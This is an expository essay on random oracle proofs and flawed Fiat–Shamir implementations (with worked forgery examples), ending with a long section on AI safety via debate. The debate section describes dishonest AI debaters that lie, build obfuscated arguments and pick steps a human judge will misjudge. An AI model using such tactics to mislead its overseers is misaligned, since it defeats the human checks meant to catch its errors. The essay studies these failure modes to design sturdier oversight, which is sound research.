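A proof of knowledge of the logarithm of h made with Schnorr's protocol can be forged if the challenge is computed as H(a), without h, and the forger can choose h. The forger picks a random group element a, computes c = H(a), picks any z, and solves the verifier's equation for h, which gives h = (g^z/a)^(1/c). In the group of powers of 2 modulo 23, if a = 9 hashes to 3 and the forger picks z = 7, then h is 3. The check passes because 2^7 and 9 × 3^3 are both 13. In a large group, the forger would have a valid proof without knowing the logarithm. Schnorr signatures avoid this problem even when the hash omits h, because a forger has to attack a public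 key that someone else chose.

Cryptographers described this flaw in the Helios voting system in 2012. *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, by Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, also lists as affected the voting system sVote and implementations of several proof systems, including Bulletproofs and Spartan. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits reported a group of these bugs, which it named Frozen Heart. On a blockchain, the flaw can let an attacker create unlimited money.

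Omitting an earlier message from a challenge is just as dangerous. SnarkJS, a popular toolkit for proofs of computation, computed most of its challenges from only the latest message, so a cheating prover could change the others. The flaw lasted from May 2021 to May 2023, and nearly 5,400 projects on GitHub used the toolkit when Nguyen and colleagues wrote. They did not know whether anyone had lost money. In September 2023, an audit found that a verifier for the blockchain network Linea omitted the last two messages from its final challenge. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov showed in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* that a prover could then make the verifier accept any false claim with certainty. The maintainers released a fix the following month, before Linea put the verifier into use.

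Even a hash input that includes every required value can be ambiguous. Some libraries let several parties share an ECDSA key and sign together, and each party has to prove that it set up its part correctly. Some of these libraries joined the items to be hashed with a fixed separator, but an item could itself contain the separator. With "|" as the separator, the lists ("a|a", "a") and ("a", "a|a") both become "a|a|a". A cheating party could therefore rearrange the messages in its proof to suit the challenges derived from the hash, without changing the hash, and recover the whole private key after a single signature. Nguyen and colleagues identify libraries from Binance, Taurus and Thorchain as vulnerable, and estimate that millions to billions of dollars may have been at risk.

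Other libraries mistakenly ran the proof only once with a large challenge, although it uses one-bit challenges and needs many repetitions. This can leave a cheater about a one in 2^32 chance of success. A live verifier would probably catch the cheater on the first attempt, but when a hash function replaces the verifier, the cheater can try four billion times in private.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reported incomplete hashing in six more systems for proving computations: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In each, the prover could choose some value v after learning the challenges. Suppose the verifier's final check reduces to 3v + 7 = 0 modulo 101, where the challenges determine the 3 and the 7. Because v is not part of the hash input, the attacker can solve the equation and submit v = 65. Hashing v would prevent this, since changing v would then change both numbers.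 In most of the six systems, the attack required solving a few linear equations like this one, and in Ceno it required solving a quadratic equation. OtterSec demonstrated the flaw by forging a proof that a program had found a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

The developers of all six systems have fixed the flaw, usually with one or two lines of code. OtterSec gives several reasons why the flaw keeps appearing. Papers usually describe the interactive protocol, where a prover cannot change what it has already sent, and leave programmers to work out what to hash. In a system with several layers, the programmers of each layer may assume that another layer does the hashing. Every hash also takes time, so programmers have a reason to leave values out. Tests rarely catch the flaw, because they mostly run an honest prover.

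All these attacks would succeed even with a true random oracle, because they exploit implementations that differ from the scheme in the proof. A careful programmer would have seen from the proof what to hash.

### Losses from the replacement itself

The random oracle model itself would fail in practice if an implementation followed the proven scheme exactly and an attack succeeded only because the hash function is a real program. In *Exploiting Vulnerable Implementations of ZK-based Cryptographic Schemes Used in the Ethereum Ecosystem*, Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues (2025) classify the known attacks on the Fiat–Shamir transform by practical importance. Their examples from practice all involve omitted hash inputs. They list the GKR attack separately, as a theoretical result with practical implications, and describe the older counterexamples as contrived.

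*The Random Oracle Model* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) similarly argues that there is no evidence that a proof's need for a random oracle indicates a weakness in the real protocol. None of these works records a loss traced to replacing the oracle with a real hash function. The Flickr forgery is not such a case, because Flickr does not seem to have relied on a proof.

Some losses could have gone unnoticed, since a verifier cannot tell a forged proof from an honest one. Attackers also tend to take the easiest route, and someone who can forge a proof by solving one linear equation has little reason to study how SHA-256 differs from a random function. The absence of known thefts that exploit this difference is therefore weaker evidence of security than thirty years of use might suggest.

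### What a clean record supports

Suppose that 30 schemes with random oracle proofs have been in use and that none has failed because a hash function replaced the oracle. If each scheme failed independently with probability p, all 30 would survive with probability (1 − p)^30, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 9.5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 10 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require about 300 schemes to survive. A clean record therefore cannot support a bound as small as those in the proofs, such as 2^-128.

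Even the 10 per cent figure is too optimistic, because the schemes are not independent. Most use SHA-256, SHA-512 or a function from the SHA-3 family, and the first two have nearly the same design. Schnorr signatures, EdDSA and ML-DSA all use the Fiat–Shamir transform. If survival depended only on the hash function, 30 schemes that shared three functions would count as three observations, and the upper bound would be 63 per cent.

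The schemes are also not a random sample. Designers choose natural schemes and would not deploy a contrived one like that of Canetti and colleagues. Standards bodies also drop candidates that run into trouble, so the list partly consists of schemes selected because they had survived. This selection matters less to a designer whose new scheme closely resembles the old ones, such as another signature that hashes a message and applies a trapdoor permutation. The record is then a fair but rough guide, because the same design habits produced both the old schemes and the new one.

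The track record of schemes with random oracle proofs is a poor guide to schemes that use hash functions in a new way. Until 2025, a list of unbroken schemes would have included the Fiat–Shamir version of GKR, which fails for circuits that compute the scheme's own hash function. The record is also short for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which have been standards for only about two years. The error in OAEP's proof took longer than that to find.

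## Whether a random oracle proof is evidence of security

The record of use is too short and too selective to say much about a new scheme, so confidence in one has to come mostly from the proof. The case for relying on random oracle proofs runs as follows:

1. The proof excludes every generic attack, meaning one that uses the hash function only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs.
2. The practical attacks that people find first are mostly generic.
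3. Any other attack has to exploit the way the scheme interacts with the code of its hash function.
4. The proof therefore makes a break less likely and shows cryptanalysts where to look for one.

Shai Halevi made the first two points in his 1998 paper with Canetti and Goldreich. Koblitz and Menezes make the last point, that a proof lets testers concentrate on its assumptions and on the attacks it does not cover.

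### What the proof excludes

The claim about generic attacks nearly restates the theorem. Koblitz and Menezes credit the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein with a similar reading, in which the idealization is a stipulation that attacks will not exploit any feature of the hash function.

A random oracle proof still doesn't rule out every generic attack. The proof may be wrong, as OAEP's first proof was. The attack may fall outside the security game, as Manger's attack on OAEP did by using error information that the game leaves out. The bound may also be too weak at the key size in use. Bellare and Rogaway's original bound for Full Domain Hash did not rule out a forger that makes 2^60 hash queries and succeeds about half the time.

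The word "generic" has also caused confusion. In his summary of the 1998 paper, Goldreich uses it for attacks that work whichever hash function the designer picks, and he reports that the paper refutes the belief that a random oracle proof rules out such attacks. The attack on the paper's altered signature scheme is generic in this sense, but it is not a black-box attack because the attacker submits the hash function's code.

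### Which attacks come first

Halevi gave no count for his impression that generic attacks are usually easier to find, but the known attacks on deployed systems partly support it. Bleichenbacher's attack, Manger's attack and the forgeries that exploit incomplete hashing would all succeed even in the random oracle model.

But a proof would have prevented only the first of these attacks. In *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, Ivan Damgård uses Bleichenbacher's attack to argue that even an inefficient reduction is worth having. Any reduction from the RSA problem would have exposed the flaw. The other attacks broke systems whose underlying schemes had proofs, because the programs leaked information or departed from the scheme. These attacks show that generic attacks are common, but not that a proof prevents them.

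Some schemes with random oracle proofs have failed when used with a specific hash function. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, the usual reason was that the function itself was broken, as MD4 and MD5 were. Cryptanalysts broke these functions by studying their code, so the attacks were not generic. Designers could fix the schemes by switching to a better function.

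Attackers can also change their habits. Koblitz and Menezes cite Brian Snow's remark that security proofs help adversaries by showing them which attacks are not worth trying. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) accepts no assumption about an attacker except a limit on computing power, because the attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for whatever the designer did not expect. A pattern observed in attacks on schemes without proofs may therefore not hold for a well-informed attacker facing a scheme with one, and assuming that it does is the weakest step in the argument.

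### Where the remaining risk lies

If a scheme has a valid random oracle proof, any attack within the proof's security game has to use the hash function's code. The fault may be in the function, as with MD5, or in the scheme, as with the uninstantiable schemes of Canetti and colleagues, which no replacement function can make secure. Defenders of the model reply that such schemes are contrived and that sensible designs are safe. That reply works only if people can tell contrived schemes from sensible ones.

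Damgård describes a scheme by Jesper Buus Nielsen that looks quite natural. If an eavesdropper records encrypted messages on a network, then breaks into some of the computers and takes their private keys, the eavesdropper should learn nothing about messages to the other computers. To prove this, cryptographers want a simulator that can fabricate ciphertexts before it knows the messages. When the eavesdropper breaks into a computer, the simulator must make the old ciphertexts appear to contain the messages that computer really received.

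Nielsen's scheme encrypts m by picking a random r and sending an encryption of r together with R(r) ⊕ m, where R is the random oracle. This is almost the scheme from Bellare and Rogaway's 1993 paper. Before it knows the message, the simulator sends an encryption of r and a random string s. When it later learns the message m₀, it sets R(r) to m₀ ⊕ s. If s is 1011 and m₀ is 0110, R(r) becomes 1101. A real hash function already has a fixed value at r, so the ciphertext can contain only one message. Nielsen proved that without a random oracle, no scheme lets a simulator match a ciphertext to a message it learns later unless the sender and receiver interact.

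The failure does not reveal any messages to the eavesdropper. Damgård says that nobody had shown whether ordinary encryption is enough against such an eavesdropper, and that most practitioners assume it is. Still, in the random oracle model, a simple scheme that nobody designed as a counterexample meets a definition that no real version of it can meet.

Goldreich doubts that "contrived" is a stable category. Cryptographers once thought it contrived to worry about attackers who can have any ciphertext decrypted, and such attacks later harmed real systems. Green argued similarly in January 2020 that whether a scheme looks artificial is a human judgement, and that there is no principled way to prove that only artificial-looking schemes fail. He thought schemes were unlikely to fail by accident, but that the risk grew with their complexity, and he mentioned systems that prove things about arbitrary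 programs. The 2025 attack broke a system of that kind. So it was good advice to look at how a scheme handles code, but that advice came from the counterexamples, and the scheme's proof contained no such warning.

### Three conclusions from one theorem

Canetti and colleagues chose to state their disagreement openly, and each wrote a separate conclusion to the 1998 paper.

Canetti calls the random oracle model a bad abstraction. Every security analysis leaves something out. Cryptographers routinely describe the computers on a network as simple programs that exchange messages, and ignore the operating system and the user interface. Canetti accepts this because a protocol that is secure in the simplified picture can be implemented securely, even if doing so is hard. The altered schemes in the paper show that this is not always true of the random oracle model, because they are secure in the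 model but have no secure implementation. He grants that the model has still produced simple and efficient protocols that resist all known attacks.

His other objection is that the model breaks the link between a scheme's security and a hard problem. Anyone who breaks Schnorr's identification scheme can compute discrete logarithms, but someone who forges Schnorr signatures by exploiting the code of SHA-256 may be no closer to computing them. The security of each scheme then becomes a separate question, which reductions were supposed to prevent. The link survives for generic forgers, which don't exploit the hash function's code, because the reduction still works on them.

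Goldreich argues that a scientific deduction needs a justification, and that nobody had justified inferring security with a real function from security with a random oracle. He thinks this should have been clear before the theorem. He accepts the model only as a sanity check for rejecting schemes that fail, since passing shows nothing about a scheme's implementations. He advised leaving random oracle proofs out of papers for the time being, because he thought readers were likely to misunderstand them.

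Halevi had hoped to explain why the method seemed to work so well, and the theorem left him uneasy. He considered three explanations. First, the success might be pure luck, which he rejected as contrary to common sense. Second, it might be illusory, with attacks still to come that take longer to find because they are not generic. He thought this less likely with every year that passed without one. Third, the schemes in use might share some unidentified feature that makes them safe. The slightly altered, insecure version of each scheme would have to lack that feature.

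Later work has given examples of the last two. The Fiat–Shamir version of GKR appeared secure until an attack using adversarially chosen circuits was published, 27 years after Halevi wrote. The 2019 lattice results identified a class of interactive proofs for which a suitable hash function exists if learning with errors is hard. Halevi advised preferring standards built on schemes with random oracle proofs to those built on schemes with no proof, but never treating a random oracle proof as the final step.

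### Attacks carry over, proofs may not

The sanity check works because an attacker can carry out an attack from the model in reality by computing the real hash function wherever the attack queries the oracle. Security does not carry over in the same way, because a real attacker can also study the function's code.

Goldreich notes in his 2006 essay that an attack that works with a random oracle can fail with a real hash function. For example, a scheme that publishes its secret key unless the hash of 0 equals SHA-256's digest of 0 is insecure with a random oracle, but with SHA-256 it never publishes the key. For natural schemes, he says, attacks carry over if the real function is pseudorandom, meaning that nobody can distinguish it from a random one by queries alone. If a generic attack succeeded with a random oracle but failed with such a function, someone could tell the two functions apart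 by running the scheme and the attack together and checking whether the attack succeeded.

A generic attack in the random oracle model is close to conclusive evidence that an ordinary scheme is insecure, but the absence of one does not rule out other kinds of attack. Failing to find a proof is weaker evidence of insecurity than finding an attack, though Green considers it a red flag.

A random oracle proof can still be evidence of security, though Goldreich maintains that it is none. Suppose a designer thinks a new scheme has a 90 per cent chance of being secure, and suppose every secure scheme would have a random oracle proof, as would one insecure scheme in five. Finding a proof then raises the probability of security to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 98 per cent. If four insecure schemes in five would have a proof, it rises only to about 92 per cent. These numbers are invented, but passing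 any check that insecure schemes fail more often than secure ones must raise confidence at least a little.

Goldreich could answer that nobody knows what share of insecure schemes would pass, and that this share changes as designers build new kinds of scheme. He also requires more than evidence that a scheme is probably secure. In his view, someone who believes a scheme is secure without a justified deduction should call that belief a conjecture.

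### The Bronze Serpent

In *Another Look at “Provable Security”*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often produces misleading papers. Yet they are among the main defenders of the random oracle model. They prefer to call a security proof an "argument", which can support a claim without making it certain, and they see no reason to trust an argument less because it uses a random oracle.

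Their main evidence is that researchers have tried hard to make the model fail and, as of their survey's last update in 2021, had found failures only in contrived protocols that violate obvious cryptographic principles. They also point out that proofs without the oracle often rely on new assumptions, and their survey lists many that turned out to be false. After 2013, for example, cryptographers proposed four versions of one assumption about multilinear maps, which are used to build obfuscators, and other researchers refuted all four.

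Koblitz and Menezes consider ideal groups much riskier than random oracles, because a well-designed hash function has no visible structure to exploit, while every real group has some. Their example is Bluetooth pairing. Two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve to agree on a key, then each displays a six-digit number for the owner to compare. A 2009 security proof by Lindell treated the points as abstract group elements and included them whole in the calculation of that number. The actual devices used only the x-coordinates. In 2018, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices can replace each y-coordinate with 0. The displayed numbers still match, and about one time in four both devices end up with the key 0.

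In his 2006 essay replying to Koblitz and Menezes, Goldreich finds it strange to ignore an existing counterexample and take comfort from the lack of a more natural one. He says researchers may not have looked for natural ones, and gives himself as an example. He also asks how anyone can claim that an ordinary hash function is as good as a random oracle without identifying the property of the oracle that the proof uses.

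Goldreich compares the random oracle model to the Bronze Serpent in the Bible, which Moses made on God's instruction to cure snakebite. Centuries later people were worshipping the serpent, and King Hezekiah had it destroyed. Goldreich writes that the model began as a good sanity check, but people came to mistake it for the real thing. He proposes abolishing it, or at least warning fiercely that security in the model gives no indication of security without it.

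The dispute is largely about whether experience counts as evidence of security. Goldreich wants security to be deduced, while Koblitz and Menezes accept a long failure to find attacks as support. Yet Goldreich also appeals to experience when he says that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis. Damgård's position is in between. He considers a random oracle proof better than nothing and useful as a sanity check, but finds a proof without the oracle highly preferable. He sees nothing wrong with deploying a scheme that has only a random oracle proof, provided the people who deploy it understand the extra risk.

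### Opinion after the 2025 attack

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) describes how the attack on GKR came about. The Ethereum Foundation planned a bounty for attacks on the Fiat–Shamir transform with the Poseidon hash function, applied to any protocol the attacker chose. It asked Ron Rothblum to review the draft announcement. He thought the wording too loose, because cryptographers had known for decades of contrived protocols for which the transform fails with every hash function. The foundation's cryptographers did not know this work. This is a single anecdote, but it fits Goldreich's complaint that people read too much into the random oracle model.

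Canetti told Quanta that programmers had made "a leap of faith" when they kept using the transform after the early counterexamples, and that it was time to rethink. He considers the attack serious because programmers often modify code to run on different systems, and an attacker could slip a malicious change into code that is hard to audit. Eylon Yogev, who helped devise one of the defences, said he believed attackers could easily use the attack to steal money.

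Others were less alarmed. Justin Thaler, of Georgetown University and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, expected real applications to avoid such programs because other programs would be more efficient. In the near term he worried more about implementation bugs, but he still wanted clarity about how dangerous the attack was. Schneier on Security described the result as an extension of a known problem to slightly less weird but still highly contrived situations. The post also says general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir are now impossible. But Goldwasser and Kalai's 2003 counterexample had already ruled out a proof for every secure protocol, and proofs for narrower classes, such as the lattice results, remain possible.

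In a February 2025 post on Cryptography Engineering, Green called the attack real, "albeit wildly contrived", and said he was struggling to decide how he felt about it. He added in a second post that, strictly speaking, the attack concerns the Fiat–Shamir transform and not random oracles in general. The attack gives no new reason to doubt Full Domain Hash or OAEP, which do not use the transform.

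These people accept the same theorem and disagree mainly about how often an attacker will be able to choose or alter the program.

Practice has changed little. Canetti told Quanta that it is hard to find a cryptographic application today whose security analysis does not use the random oracle model. In April 2026, more than a year after the attack became public, Ngo and Kim published certificates that let a user check the result of a learning algorithm against the user's own data. Each certificate lists the statistical questions the algorithm asked about its data and the answers it received. The user reruns the algorithm with those answers, then tests all the answers in one batch.

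Ngo and Kim need a random oracle only for algorithms that use randomness. A dishonest company could pick random values that suit it, so the company has to derive them with the Fiat–Shamir transform. Ngo and Kim prove soundness for these algorithms in the random oracle model, but only if the algorithm draws fresh randomness a fixed number of times, because the loss in soundness grows exponentially with that number.

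## Ideal overseers in AI safety via debate

Random oracle proofs idealize a hash function, which is a program that anyone can read, whereas proofs about debate idealize a human judge, among other things. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions that people can neither answer nor check unaided. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards only winning.

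Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of a full comparison. If both debaters always choose their best reply, that line is evidence about the arguments they didn't make, much as a novice can tell which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game. Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues consider that an empirical question, but they also proved a theorem about debate under ideal conditions.

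### Debate and PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Without debaters, such a judge could answer only questions that it can solve in polynomial time, although one system proposing solutions would let it also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check.

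The proof uses a textbook fact. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a fast program H such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, for which H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1. Alice chooses the "there is" values, Bob chooses the "for every" values, and the judge runs H to decide who wins. Alice can always win if the answer is yes, and Bob can always win if it is no.

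Counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven, with four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. There are only two from 8 to 15, so Bob picks that half. Alice then has to split her three, and claims one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15, then 14 to 15, and finally 15, which Alice has to call prime. The judge only has to add a few small numbers and check that 15 is 3 × 5. For numbers of up to 1,000 bits, the debate takes about 1,000 rounds, while the best known way to count the primes directly takes about 2^500 steps.

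### The judge, the play and the training

The theorem lets the theorist choose a judge who suits the problem and never makes a mistake, whereas a real debate depends on the abilities its judges happen to have. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. They infer from the theorem that above some level of judging ability, only the strength of the AI systems limits debate, but they don't know whether people reach that level.

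Irving and colleagues also describe a debate over a long mathematical proof in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". Someone who doesn't know these terms can still check that the inference has a valid form. But a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical, and Irving and colleagues expect readers to find the procedure unsettling.

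The theorem also assumes optimal play, which can require unlimited computing power. Actual systems only approximate optimal play, and Irving and colleagues admit they have no solid argument that nearly optimal debaters are nearly honest. If one debater is much stronger than the other, the weaker one may miss its opponent's lies, though using the same network for both avoids this mismatch.

Finally, training has to find the optimal strategies. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, reliably finds them. Both debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a version that starts lying again. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and ask for experiments.

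### Human judgement as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) weakened the assumption about computing power. In its model, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited time. The paper represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. This oracle is unrelated to the random oracle, except that both are black boxes.

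One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan tells the reviewer to search the literature, drop studies with clear flaws and analyse the rest. Each decision about whether a study is flawed takes a call to the oracle, so a long review needs many calls. In the debate, Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step. Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements therefore stays constant however long the review is. During training, the debaters predict what people would say, and a person is needed only for the final check.

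People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle answer yes with some probability. Alice has to state that probability, for instance by claiming that three quarters of raters would call a particular study flawed. If Bob challenges the figure, raters judge the study and the verifier compares the results with Alice's figure. Small errors in these figures can add up. A plan that needs 1,000 yes answers succeeds about 90 per cent of the time if each has probability 0.9999, but only 37 per cent of the time if each has probability 0.999. The theorem therefore assumes that the plan is K-Lipschitz, meaning that shifting every oracle probability by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by less than K·δ.

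The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the plan. For a plan of a million steps, debate saves judgements only if K is well below 1,000. The constant factor is also large, since even with K = 1 the published protocol draws about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. It rejects Alice's figure if it is off by 1/600 or more. The protocol was designed only to prove that the number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the plan, so a practical version could probably use far fewer.

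*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the dispute is about the output of a circuit with 2^20 gates, about a million. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 20 bits of Bob's pointer and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, 23 bits in all. The paper proves that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, for inputs of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra information that depends only on the input's length. The model gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and the count treats every bit as equally easy for a person to understand.

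### Why debate uses two provers

The proof for debate still works if H consults an oracle during its computation, because the debaters only choose values and the judge only runs H. Complexity theorists say that such a result relativizes.

Adi Shamir, who co-invented the Fiat–Shamir transform, proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. His proof does not relativize. Like the GKR protocol, it rewrites the problem as polynomials over a finite field and tests them at random points. For example, the formula "not a" becomes 1 − a, which is −4 when a is 5. A person, however, can't answer a question in which a yes-or-no item has the value 5.

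Richard Chang, Goldreich and colleagues proved in 1994 that for almost every oracle, a single prover cannot convince the verifier on all of PSPACE. Shamir's theorem shows that a single prover can do so without an oracle, so the result refuted the "random oracle hypothesis", that relations between complexity classes which hold for almost every oracle also hold without one. Here too, a result that held with an oracle failed without it. Access to the hash function's code helped a dishonest prover in the attacks on Fiat–Shamir, whereas access to the computation's code helps the honest verifier in Shamir's theorem, but a human judge has no such code to provide.

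Irving's rule of thumb is that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it works with an arbitrary oracle, because nobody can write down the function people compute when they answer questions. He doesn't consider this condition sufficient, since it doesn't account for what the AI systems themselves cannot work out.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept the rule but look for cases where one prover is enough. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. An earlier result shows that no single-prover proof can cover every computation that uses an oracle, because the output may depend on every single answer and the verifier would have to check them all. They therefore consider computations that are ε-robust, which means that the output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. One of their protocols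 works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question it asked the oracle, with the answer.
2. It commits to the list with a tree of hashes and proves that the computation accepts if these answers are right.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the real oracle.

If ε is 1 per cent, a list with more than 1 per cent false answers passes 200 checks at most about 13 per cent of the time, and 700 checks less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The verifier still needs a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check work that people don't know how to do at all.

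### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of the debate game with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to fix several problems, but could not fix one, which is that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate.

For another example with prime numbers, let N be the product of two large secret primes, like the modulus in an RSA signature. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that N is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor N, which is infeasible under the same assumption that makes RSA signatures secure.

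In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could always find the wrong half because the theorem gave him unlimited computing power. A real Bob might have to guess, and if one step in 100 is wrong, he would expose the lie one time in 100. The judge can't simply side with Bob whenever an argument is long and nobody finds a flaw, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano thought this problem of obfuscated arguments might be an important limit on amplification too, so it bears on HCH, amplification's imagined endpoint. Researchers who sketched a safety case based on debate list the absence of obfuscated arguments among its main assumptions.

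Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, so an honest Bob can check them all and find the wrong one. This limits the debate to questions with a complete written argument of manageable length. The prime-counting debate needed no such argument because it examined only the parts in dispute.

### Prover–estimator debate

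Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the step-by-step narrowing but changed Bob's job. Bob no longer has to find the error. He estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to find an error in his estimates:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
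3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to examine further and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, Alice gains or loses in proportion to the size of Bob's error, depending on whether she named its direction correctly. In every round but the last, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his probabilities for its parts. In the last round, it uses human judgement.

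Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, or about 0.01 if she hides the flaw again in the next round, and Alice gets almost no reward. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any Alice there is a Bob, not much more powerful than she is, whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth on average.

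For an honest Alice to win, the decomposition must also be ρ-stable. This means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε, however the changes are correlated. For example, the claim that most studies find a drug effective is 4-stable when two thirds of them do. To deny it completely, Bob must give the supporting studies an average 25 per cent chance of being wrong, so Alice can point to one of them and collect a sizeable reward.

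A proof of 100 steps that all have to be right is not stable. Bob can give each step a 99 per cent chance of being correct and still maintain that the conclusion is certainly false, because exactly one unknown step might be wrong. Even if Alice knows that every step is correct, she can show only that Bob's estimate for a step is off by 1 per cent. The same happens if N is prime and Alice argues range by range that it has no factors. Her honest argument looks like the obfuscated one, and the protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety. They also argue that arguments that depend so delicately on many imprecise human judgements deserve suspicion. An honest Alice may still win if she can find a more stable argument for the same answer.

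The guarantee can also require Bob to do a lot of computation. In a debate with d levels and q subclaims at each level, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and Bob must keep a dishonest Alice's gains well below that. His computation grows with the inverse square of the margin and with q·2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten.

The standard way to split a computation is to claim that its first half and its second half are both correct, but this decomposition is only 2-stable. For a computation of a million steps, d is 20 and the honest reward can be as small as one in two million, so Bob's work includes a factor of more than 10^12. Checking every step would take less work. The protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than q.

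The theorem guarantees that a suitable Bob exists for each fixed Alice, but training still has to find him. In its list of open problems, the UK government's AI Security Institute notes that an honest Alice has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pick. It also asks whether a new version of the protocol could bring back counterarguments, which this one drops.

The main theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities of the subclaims, and the corrected one uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three researchers who found and fixed the mistake joined the paper as co-authors. Like OAEP's first proof, the original proof failed within its own ideal model, before anyone had replaced the ideal judge with a person.

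### Judges who make mistakes

Experiments test how debate works with imperfect judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), language models debated questions about a short story that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had trained by self-play to win.

In earlier studies of the same kind of question, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no benefit from debate, while Michael and colleagues (2023) found one. Michael and colleagues attributed the difference to their set-up. Their judges could not read the story but could question the debaters and decide when the debate ended, whereas Parrish's judges could read the story for a short time. If they are right, debate helps most when the judge knows much less than the debaters and can ask them for more information. These experiments create that gap in knowledge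 by hiding a text, which is easier than finding a system that reasons better than its judge.

Irving and colleagues tested debate with an image classifier as judge. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one it had to name in advance.

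| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, lie fixed in advance | Honest debater wins, lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Much of the gain comes from requiring the liar to commit to one story. These debaters searched for good moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested strong play rather than the play that training would produce.

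A liar who plays well finds the judge's weaknesses, so the remaining errors followed a pattern. The judge's mistakes with random pixels were spread fairly widely, but successful lies mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For instance, a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

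This matters for protocols in which a debater picks the question that the judge answers. Suppose a judge misjudges one question in 1,000, independently, and an honest Alice writes out an argument of 1,000 steps. If the judge checked a random step, they would err in one debate in 1,000. But a dishonest Bob who can predict the judge's mistakes can pick a step that the judge will misjudge, and about 63 per cent of arguments contain at least one.

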